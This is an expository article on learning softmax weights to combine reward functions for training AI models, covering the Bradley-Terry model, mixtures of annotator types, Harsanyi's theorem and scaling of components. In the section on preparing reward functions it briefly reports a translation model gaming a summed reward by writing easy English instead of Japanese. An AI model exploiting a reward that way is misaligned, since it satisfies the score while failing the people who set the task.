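# Learning softmax weights for a combination of reward functions

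## What it means to combine reward functions with softmax weights

Suppose a developer is training an AI assistant and wants its responses to be helpful, harmless and short. Each criterion has its own *reward function*, a rule that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better. These scores can conflict, and the training algorithm needs a single number to make a response more or less likely. Developers usually get that number by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. Softmax weighting is one way to choose the weights. The developer starts with unconstrained numbers, applies the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that sum to one, and adjusts the original numbers until the combined score agrees with choices people have made.

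Take a user who asks how many ibuprofen tablets they can have in a day while on a blood thinner. Response A spends three paragraphs on the risk of bleeding and tells them to ring a pharmacist. Response B gives a number in one line. With invented scores:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Response B | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| A minus B | −2 | 6 | −2 |

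B is ahead on two counts and A is far ahead on the third. Conflicts like this are ordinary. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained language models on helpfulness together with harmlessness, and on helpfulness together with humour, and they treat the clash between helpfulness and harmlessness as a standard example of human preferences pulling apart. (Brevity is an addition for the sake of the illustration.)

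### Rewards, policies and choices

Training changes a *policy*, the system's rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, and uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward usually comes once, at the end.

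The thermostat's reward is a fixed part of its environment. A language model's reward more often comes from a *reward model*, a network that developers train to imitate human judgements. A combination can include reward functions of either kind. For example, the reward for brevity might be the negative of the word count, whereas harmlessness is hard to score without a learned model.

To learn anything from people, the developer also needs a link between scores and choices, since people mostly supply choices: this response rather than that one. The standard link is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. In its original setting, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, it estimates the fixed ability of players from games whose results are partly chance. With responses in place of players it reads

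$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that a person prefers A to B and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out: adding ten to both rewards leaves the prediction where it was.

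The logistic shape follows from an assumption about noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes random utility models, in which a person's impression of each response is its true reward plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the response with the higher impression. The distribution of the disturbance determines the curve, and a Gumbel distribution yields the logistic, which economists call the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds a caution that is important for weights: when the people supplying the choices disagree with one another, the formula is also an assumption about how to aggregate their views.

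### The weighted reward and the simplex

Write $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for the component reward functions, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. The weighted reward is

$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

*Scalarisation* turns several objectives into one number, and a weighted sum is the linear way to do it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends the weighted sum with an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000, that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and generally suffice, and that any nonlinearity can go inside the individual terms. For example, if length matters only beyond 300 words, the brevity reward can stay flat up to 300 words and fall after that, and the combination is still a weighted sum. Linear rewards are also easier to interpret. However, no reshaping of individual terms lets a sum express that a very bad score on one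 objective should cancel out the others, no matter how good they are.

Softmax weights lie in the *simplex*, the set of weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. With two components, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the $(w_1, w_2)$ plane, so a single number, the position along the segment, determines both weights.

With three components, the simplex is a triangle. At each corner, one component has all the weight. That component has zero weight along the opposite edge, and at the centre each component has a weight of one third. A component's weight is proportional to the distance from the edge where it is zero, so the point for weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 lies towards the first component's corner and fairly close to the edge where the third component's weight is zero.

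### From logits to weights

The *softmax* turns any list of real numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, known as *logits*, into a point on the simplex:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Exponentiating makes every entry positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. In the running example:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
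| Logit | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Exponential | 2.718 | 1.649 | 0.607 | 4.974 |
| Weight | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 1.000 |

With these weights, the weighted reward is 1.75 for response A and 1.10 for response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of 0.65 corresponds to a 66% chance that a person prefers A.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) explains the name "softmax" as a combination of "soft" and "argmax". A hard argmax gives all the weight to the largest logit, while the softmax gives the largest logit the most weight and every other logit some weight. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) uses "softargmax", which is clearer because some of the optimisation literature uses "softmax" for a smoothed maximum that returns a single number.

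Under softmax, equal logits give equal weights. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and $K$ logits have only $K-1$ degrees of freedom. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) includes a short proof that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. In the table, the logits for helpfulness and harmlessness differ by 0.5, and the ratio of their weights is 0.547/0.331, or about 1.65, which matches $e^{0.5}$.

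A developer can choose the initial weights for training and calculate logits that produce them. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, taking the logarithm of each and subtracting the average of the three logarithms gives logits of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the weights unchanged.

Larger gaps between the logits push the weights towards a corner of the simplex. Multiplying the logits in the table by four produces weights of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. With finite logits, the weights never reach a corner, or even an edge, because an exponential is never zero. In formal terms, the softmax maps into the interior of the simplex (Gao and Pavel). A component that should have no weight will therefore keep a small positive weight until somebody removes the component by hand.

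The softmax that produces reward weights runs over the reward components. It is easy to confuse with the softmax used to model preferences, which runs over the options and returns choice probabilities, and a single model can contain both. The Bradley-Terry model is a softmax over two responses, with their rewards as the logits, and it extends to more than two. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) models a user's choice among several options by exponentiating each option's reward and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the formula puts no constraint on the feature weights.

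### Why constrain the weights at all

A linear reward does not require its weights to lie on the simplex. Ordinary logistic regression on the component score differences would return *signed weights*, which may be negative and need not sum to one. It would fit the recorded choices at least as well, so the simplex constraint has to be justified by something other than fit.

Softmax weights are useful partly because people outside the project can understand and dispute a statement like "Helpfulness has 55% of the weight." But a weight is a share of influence only when the component scores vary over comparable ranges. In the example, harmlessness has only a third of the weight and still decides the outcome, because the two responses differ by six points on harmlessness and by two on everything else.

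The constraint also prevents the fit from reversing a component's sign. Suppose that the people who compared responses tended to pick the longer one. An unconstrained fit might then give brevity a weight of −0.3, and training would reward the assistant for padding. Under a softmax, the weight on brevity could fall close to zero but not below it. Whether this is desirable depends on how sure the developer is that each component has the right sign. If shorter answers really were worse for these users, a negative weight would reveal the mistake, while a softmax weight near zero would suggest only that brevity hardly matters.

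Weights on the simplex also make the weighted reward an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest component scores. Free weights don't have this limit. Multiplying all three weights in the example by ten leaves every ranking of responses unchanged but raises the predicted chance that a person prefers A from 66% to 99.9%. The simplex constraint separates the balance between components from the overall confidence of the predictions. Practitioners usually set that confidence with a single positive scale factor, $\beta$, which multiplies the weighted reward inside the Bradley-Terry model. The calculations here use $\beta = 1$.

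Finally, a softmax simplifies training. Gradient descent improves a set of numbers by repeated small steps, and a step taken directly on the weights can leave the simplex, for instance by landing on 0.65, 0.40 and −0.05. *Projected* gradient descent corrects this by moving to the nearest permitted point after each step, here 0.625, 0.375 and 0. With a softmax, the steps are taken on the logits, which can be any real numbers, and the resulting weights are always valid. The projection is not difficult to compute, so the softmax is more a convenience than a necessity, but it allows standard training software to be used unmodified.

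### Averaging rewards and averaging people

The word "mixture" can refer to two different models here. The first averages the component rewards and then predicts a choice from that average. In the second, the population contains several types of people, and the model predicts each type's choice separately and averages the probabilities. The difference between A and B on component $k$ is $d_k = r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)$. For the mixture of types, $q_m$ is the share of people who belong to type $m$, and $D_m$ is the difference between A and B under that type's own reward function.

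| | Weighted reward | Mixture of types of people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | $\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$ | $\sum_m q_m\, \sigma(D_m)$ |
| Order of operations | average, then apply $\sigma$ | apply $\sigma$, then average |
| Ibuprofen example | 66% | 41% |

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) studies the weighted reward. A vector of weights multiplies the differences in features, and a fixed curve converts the total into a probability. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) includes the components of the mixture of types. It assumes a population of human types, each with its own reward function and Bradley-Terry formula. Averaging those formulas, weighted by the size of each type, gives the probability that a person drawn at random prefers A.

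The last row of the table uses the same three numbers, 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, first as weights and then as shares of the population. In the mixture, each person cares about only one component. Those who care about helpfulness or brevity choose A 12% of the time, and those who care about harmlessness almost always choose it. Averaged by population share, A is chosen 41% of the time, so it loses more often than it wins, whereas it wins more often when the numbers are used as weights.

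The two models differ because they apply the logistic curve at different points. The weighted reward combines the scores before applying the curve, so the six-point lead on harmlessness counts in full and outweighs two smaller deficits. The mixture applies the curve to each group's preference before combining them, so people who care about harmlessness add at most their 33% share to the total, however dangerous response B may be.

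When the differences are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight and the order of operations hardly matters. If every difference in the example were a tenth as large, the weighted reward would predict 51.6% and the mixture 51.5%. Both models could therefore fit a dataset of small differences about equally well, and a developer could not tell from a good fit which one describes the people who made the choices.

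Fitting a weighted reward produces one reward function, ready for training a policy. Fitting a mixture of types produces several reward functions and an estimate of how common each type is, so someone still has to decide what the assistant should be trained to do. Softmax weights for combining reward functions are the weights in a weighted reward, although the shares in a mixture also sum to one and programmers often compute them with a softmax.

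Anyone using the method makes a series of decisions, each of which depends on the one before. They first decide what the weights should represent, because predicting choices and recovering someone's true priorities are separate goals. They then choose the component reward functions and put their scores on comparable scales. Only then does it make sense to fit the logits and ask whether one set of weights will suit everyone or whether different people or prompts need their own. Finally, they train a policy on the weighted reward and check what it has learned to do. At any stage, they may find that a rule other than a weighted sum would suit their purpose better.

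## What the weights can say about people's values

A weight of 0.55 on helpfulness could describe how much helpfulness matters, how much influence the people who care about it should have, or how likely the helpfulness score is to be the right thing to pursue. The softmax returns the same kind of number in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from the fit which meaning applies. The developer has to choose a meaning before fitting the weights, because each one needs different evidence and can go wrong in a different way.

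### Importance, influence and credence

If weights measure *importance*, they set a rate of exchange between scores. With weights of 0.547 on helpfulness and 0.331 on harmlessness, one more point of harmlessness makes up for losing about 0.6 points of helpfulness. People whose priorities match the weights should be equally willing to make that trade whether a response is dangerous or already very safe, because the rates in a weighted sum never change. A developer can test this by offering people such trades, once each scale has points with a fixed meaning.

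A weight can be read as the *influence* of a person or group. One component might come from patients' choices and another from pharmacists', and a weight of 0.3 on the second would give pharmacists 30% of the influence. The developer then has to justify the split, which could be based on headcount, expertise or how much each group stands to lose. They also have to justify assuming that a point on the patients' scale matters as much as a point on the pharmacists'.

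A weight can also be a *credence*, the probability that a component is the right reward function and the others are mistaken. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) is about what to do when two learned reward functions conflict. In one example, Alice tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually preferred cheaper ones. The first reward function takes off one point per dollar and nine per hour, and the second takes off nine per dollar and one per hour.

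| Flight | Reward from what Alice says | Reward from what Alice does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that gives each source a 50% credence and has to book immediately should take the $2 flight, although neither source ranks it first. Expected reward is a sum weighted by probabilities, so reading the weights as credences justifies adding the scores here. If the credence in what Alice says rises to 60%, the assistant should take the $6 flight. But an assistant that can ask Alice should ask her, and it can only see a reason to ask if it keeps track of its uncertainty, which is lost when the reward functions are averaged into one.

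Credences usually come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by how well it explains each source. This works when the developer's model of each source is sound. But suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast, perhaps to impress her friends, and almost always eats cake. Every candidate explains at least one source very badly, so all the products are tiny, and scaling them up to sum to one is likely to produce useless credences.

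As an alternative, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*. Their algorithm simulates an agent that follows the first reward function for a randomly chosen share of the time and the second for the rest, then looks for the single reward function that best explains the mixed behaviour. Repeating this many times gives a spread of reward functions. They prove that an agent following any of these functions does no worse, by the true reward, than an agent following the worse of the two originals.

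How wide the spread should be depends on which mistakes the developer fears. The same researchers tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step is reversible. One reward function gave 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. If both 3s might be errors, the person may want pasta, so the agent should leave the flour alone. If the developer trusts the original functions about which dishes to make, pasta is ruled out because neither leads to it, so the agent should make dough and wait. The main algorithm made dough, while a variant that lets each number be wrong independently left the flour alone. The conflict between guarding against wrong rewards and trusting the behavior they lead to doesn't depend on the size of the environment.

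### Harsanyi's theorem

When the components belong to people, the best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked with *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In modern form his theorem has these premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. That is, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect for that person is always the one with the higher average utility, counting each outcome by its probability.
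2. The overall ranking, of what is better all things considered, obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called *ex ante Pareto*.

It follows that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives this using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, and the overall scale runs from 0 if both get coconuts to 1 if both get bananas. An apple has utility $a$ for Ann, which means that she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. A strawberry has utility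 $s$ for Bob, defined in the same way.

Consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. Writing $V$ for overall value, with Ann's fruit first,

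$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the pair is the sum of two separate values, one for each person. Next, let $w_{\text{Ann}}$ be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann's apple is worth a probability $a$ of a banana to her, and Bob has a coconut regardless, so $V(\text{apple, coconut}) = a\,w_{\text{Ann}}$. The same reasoning for Bob gives

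$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = w_{\text{Ann}}\,a + w_{\text{Bob}}\,s.$$

If both people get bananas, the left side is 1 and so are both utilities, so the weights sum to one. The third premise makes them positive. On these scales, Harsanyi's weights lie in the interior of the simplex, which is exactly where a softmax puts them. (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that his 1955 version used a weaker Pareto premise, which left room for weights that are not positive.)

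The coin tosses also show why someone might object to the sum. In the first toss, Ann and Bob always do equally well or badly relative to what they hoped for, but in the second, one of them always gets a coconut and the other doesn't. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto, and the sum doesn't follow without that condition.

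The argument also doesn't apply to criteria such as brevity, because brevity has no preferences between gambles and nothing is good or bad *for* it. A developer who weights criteria needs a different justification, for instance that people trade them off at a roughly constant rate.

### Units, and comparing one person with another

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. Suppose Ann and Bob have to agree on one outing, and each gets a utility of 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other's. With equal weights, the two outings tie. Now multiply Ann's utilities by ten. Her new utilities of 10 and 0 describe her choices between prospects exactly as well as 1 and 0 did, but with equal weights her outing now wins by 5 to 0.5. To restore the tie, her weight has to fall to 0.091 and Bob's rise to 0.909, which means her softmax logit drops by $\ln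 10$, or about 2.3, relative to his.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the same point by noting that, since each utility's unit is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the utilities and write the result as a plain sum. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism, in which the weights are still undetermined.

Choosing the weights means comparing how much different people gain. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of a spare concert ticket that he wants to give to whichever friend would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much utility each friend would gain, but he doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall. A sum of utilities requires comparing gains, while a rule that protects the worst-off person requires comparing overall levels. To estimate someone's gain, he imagines having that person's tastes, upbringing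 and history. He admits that these estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but argues that they are still meaningful. He expects hopeless cases to be rare, and gives the example of an outsider trying to judge how much the admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it. It is harder to be this optimistic about an assistant with users in a hundred countries, because their gains have to be compared across cultures.

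If such comparisons are possible, equal weights are a natural choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Everyone then has the same utility function and counts equally. But equal weights count everyone equally only after somebody has found the common unit for measuring well-being.

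The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later formalised. The theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles, and a person's attitude to gambling may not track how well off they are. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, but if one has ten units and the other has none, the total is 3.16. Adding up utilities would then favour the equal split. This is prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. A utilitarian would be indifferent, because total well-being is ten in both cases.

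Harsanyi's defenders reply that Sen assumes a measure of well-being that may not exist. Greaves argues that the word "well-being" did not refer to any one quantity before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to use choices under risk to make it precise. She compares the word to "size" in the claim that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to the boxes' edges, faces or volume. On her view the dispute is largely about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a related defence by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it settles the dispute.

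Reward learning has a version of Sen's problem that is, if anything, worse, because ordinary preference data contain no gambles. A Bradley-Terry reward difference reflects how consistently people choose one response over another. Someone who always picks British spelling over American, but doesn't much mind, produces a larger difference than someone who wavers between two answers about their own cancer treatment. A developer who adds up rewards learned from different people is therefore treating consistency of choice as strength of feeling.

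### When people expect different things

Harsanyi assumed that people agree about the probabilities and differ only in what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied people who also disagree about the facts. He considered a machine that acts for two people, its *principals*, under a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs. Critch proved that the machine must then, over time, give more priority to the principal whose beliefs better predicted what it observes.

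*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will give a whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this policy.

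A robot with fixed weights can't offer them that deal. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour; between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts it in half; above 2/3, Alice gets it all. (Exactly at the boundaries the robot is indifferent between two of these options, and neither choice gives both people 27.) The theorem prescribes multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed:

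$$w_{\text{Alice}} : w_{\text{Bob}} = 0.5 \times 0.9 : 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.9 : 0.1.$$

After a red cake, Alice's weight is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. The update adds the logarithm of each person's predicted probability to their logit, so the gap between Alice's and Bob's logits grows by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The robot uses the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, but to settle a bet between Alice and Bob, not to form a credence. When the principals hold the same beliefs, their predicted probabilities are equal and the weights don't change, which is Harsanyi's case.

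The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Even then, the value of the gain is open to question. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. The bet yields 30 points of utility in total, compared with 40 when the robot cuts the cake in half, and it leaves one of them with nothing. Greaves reports a relevant objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont: people may be the final authority on their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. If a patient wrongly believes that a supplement is harmless, it would be strange for a medical assistant to give the patient's interests less weight as evidence of the harm comes in. Settling bets seems much more reasonable for two companies that understand the contract they are negotiating.

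### A 60/40 split

Suppose that a developer collects 100 comparisons. In each one, response A scores a point higher than response B on the first component and a point lower on the second, so the difference between them is always $d = (1, -1)$. People choose A in 60 of the comparisons and B in 40. What weights should training produce?

For the weighted reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose A with probability $\sigma(\beta(w_1 - w_2))$, where $\beta$ is the scale factor. The fit sets this equal to 0.6, so

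$$w_1 - w_2 = \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{\beta} = \frac{0.405}{\beta}.$$

Together with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, this determines both weights. The other models give different answers to the same data:

| What the number stands for | Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Weighted reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| Importance | Weighted reward, $\beta = 4$ | 0.551 | 0.449 |
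| Share of people | Mixture of types who always choose by their own component | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Share of people | Mixture of types who choose with noise, $\beta = 1$ | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| Credence | Bayes' rule from even odds, $\beta = 1$ | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Neither weighted reward returns 60/40. A large $\beta$ means the model treats people's choices as consistent, so a slight imbalance in the weights is enough to explain a slight majority, while a small $\beta$ requires a bigger imbalance. A $\beta$ of about 2.03 would produce weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the match is a coincidence, because the same $\beta$ would produce 0.84 and 0.16 if there were 80 choices for A instead of 60. With $\beta = 1$, no weights on the simplex give A a probability above 73%, so any larger majority drives the fit towards a corner.

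The mixture of types returns 60/40 if the developer has described the types correctly. If the population consists of people who always choose by the first component and people who always choose by the second, the shares are 60% and 40%. If the developer instead assumes that each type makes noisy choices with $\beta = 1$, the estimated share of the first type rises to 71.6%, because some people of that type would then have chosen B. Both assumptions fit the data equally well, and so does a population in which everybody is torn and picks A six times in ten.

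In the credence row, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward function by $e$, and each choice of B divides them by $e$. The net lead of 20 choices gives odds of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one. Yet both hypotheses fit the data poorly, as one predicts that people choose A 73% of the time and the other predicts 27%. Bayes' rule assigns almost all the probability to the less bad of two wrong models, which is the kind of overconfidence that Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about. This may also help tell the readings apart, because as data accumulate, a credence moves towards a corner of the simplex, while importance weights and population shares normally settle somewhere inside it.

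Training a policy on the weighted reward skews the split further. With either value of $\beta$, the first component has the larger weight, so A scores higher than B. A policy that maximises the weighted reward therefore always picks A, and the 40% never get the response they prefer. Regularisation, which penalises the policy for moving far from the model that training started from, can reduce this effect, but the reward itself gives the policy no incentive to pick B some of the time.

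*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation as a game in which the system picks a response before it learns which user it is facing. Its best strategy is to always pick the majority's choice, which satisfies 60% of users in the 60/40 case. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% on average ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), although it sounds fairer. If the system knew the user's preference first, it could satisfy everyone, which no choice of shared weights can do.

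### Learning a distribution from pooled choices

Often the developer has no record of who made which choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) learns an *ensemble* from such pooled comparisons. The ensemble consists of several reward functions with nonnegative shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to 1. For each pair of responses, every reward function votes for the response it scores higher, and its vote is multiplied by its share. Softmax weights multiply the rewards instead. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* when the share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the squared gap between these two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses.

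In the 60/40 example, a single reward function assigns every vote to A, which leaves a gap of 0.4 and a squared error of 0.16. Two reward functions with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce the error to zero.

Halpern and colleagues do not claim that the ensemble reveals which groups exist, because pooled comparisons can't show this. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, but B is everyone's second choice in the first and C is in the second. A developer looking for a compromise would want to know which population they have, but couldn't learn this from any amount of pooled pairwise data.

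They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of how annotators split on every pair. Approximate calibration takes less computation, and an ensemble whose size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ can bring the error down to $\varepsilon$. The practical training method builds one reward model at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error.

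Another theorem shows that the developer can remove extreme members, meaning reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than necessary, while worsening calibration by only a limited amount. This guarantee is weak where people are deeply divided. In the 60/40 example, even the best single reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time, so the theorem's cut-off for an extreme member is at least 80%. The minority's reward function disagrees only 60% of the time, so it is kept. Keeping it is probably right, but much stranger reward functions could also fall below the cut-off.

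In the experiments, the ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward function, and their members differed from one another. That baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because a deterministic reward function can only predict that everyone prefers A or that nobody does, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict 60% here. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that it gives the system options after training that a single weighted reward does not. Each reward function gets its own policy, and the system can show the user several answers, merge them into one, pick the policy that suits the user's declared preferences, or draw a policy at random according to the shares.

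### Who sets the weights

Fitting weights to data gives authority to whoever supplied the comparisons, even though it means nobody has to defend a number. Barreto and colleagues point out that averaging these people's opinions makes sense only if they are representative of the people the system will serve. Paid annotators who rate medical answers, for example, may never have taken a blood thinner. Even with a perfectly representative sample, a fit that predicts choices well gives everyone the majority's view. Whether that is acceptable depends on the question, though it may be fine for the length of a recipe.

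Designers influence the fitted weights more than a table of those weights shows. They choose the components, the units and $\beta$. In the 60/40 example, changing $\beta$ alone moved the first weight from 0.703 to 0.551, although people's preferences stayed the same. Designers can also have good reasons to set a weight directly, as with harmlessness, where the person asking is often not the person who would get hurt. If they do so openly, others can at least question their choice.

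The remaining option is to involve the people affected. Critch treats the weights as something the parties bargain over, and worries that if bargaining is too difficult, they will give up and build rival systems. This fits companies and governments, which can leave the negotiations. A patient using a hospital's chatbot usually can't, so they have little bargaining power unless the hospital or the law provides some.

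It is also hard for people to argue sensibly about a weight of 0.3 when its meaning depends on units that few of them will see. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes work on a small portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal across a wide range of ways to combine the objectives, so that human decision-makers can compare policies before committing to a formula. For the ibuprofen assistant, patients and pharmacists could see how four or five policies answer the same questions and argue over the answers.

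## Preparing the reward functions before they are weighted

A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on the units of that score. Take two uncorrelated components with a weight of 0.5 each. Over the responses that the developer compares, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the weighted reward is

$$0.5^2 \times 1^2 + 0.5^2 \times 10^2 = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25,$$

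and the first component supplies 0.25 of it, about 1%. If both scores follow a bell curve, the weighted reward ranks two responses in the same order as the second component 97% of the time. It agrees with the first component 53% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

Mismatches of this size do happen. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training a language model on two rewards, one that always lies between 0 and 1 and one that measures the model's certainty on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When the researchers added the raw scores, the certainty reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Llama model to translate English into Japanese using the sum of its accuracy and readability scores. The model ended up writing easy English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99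 for readability.

### Effective weight

The *effective weight* of a component is its weight times the spread of its reward differences:

$$e_k = w_k\, s_k, \qquad s_k = \text{standard deviation of } d_k \text{ over the pairs.}$$

The spread of the score differences between responses to the same prompt matters more than the spread of the scores themselves, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only those differences. A reward model may score every answer to a tax question low and every poem high, which widens the spread of its scores without affecting any comparison. In the example above, the effective weights are in the ratio 1 to 10.

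Exam designers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the term "effective weight" to psychometrics in the late 1960s, where it means the covariance between the weighted component and the total, divided by the variance of the total. It therefore also counts whatever the component shares with the others, and it can be negative. The paper gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others.

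The same calculation works for noise. In *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2016) considers an exam in which 100 multiple-choice questions make up 60% of the score range and four free-response questions make up the other 40%. The free-response part accounts for 42% of the real differences between candidates but about 68% of the measurement error. So a component can have about the right overall influence and still be the main source of noise.

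### Choosing a common scale

| Preparation | What it treats as equal across components | Can other weights undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation of the differences | A typical gap between two responses | Yes |
| Map a fixed minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 | The whole range from worst to best | Yes |
| Divide by the gain of a policy trained on that component alone | The most that training can achieve | Yes |
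| Subtract the score of a reference response | Matching the reference | Nothing to undo, as it cancels out of every comparison |
| Replace scores with ranks among the candidates | One place in the ranking | No |
| Bend the scores with a curve | Depends on the curve | No |

The first four only change units. If the developer divides each component by $s_k$, the original predictions come back with

$$w'_k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_j w_j s_j}, \qquad \beta' = \beta \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

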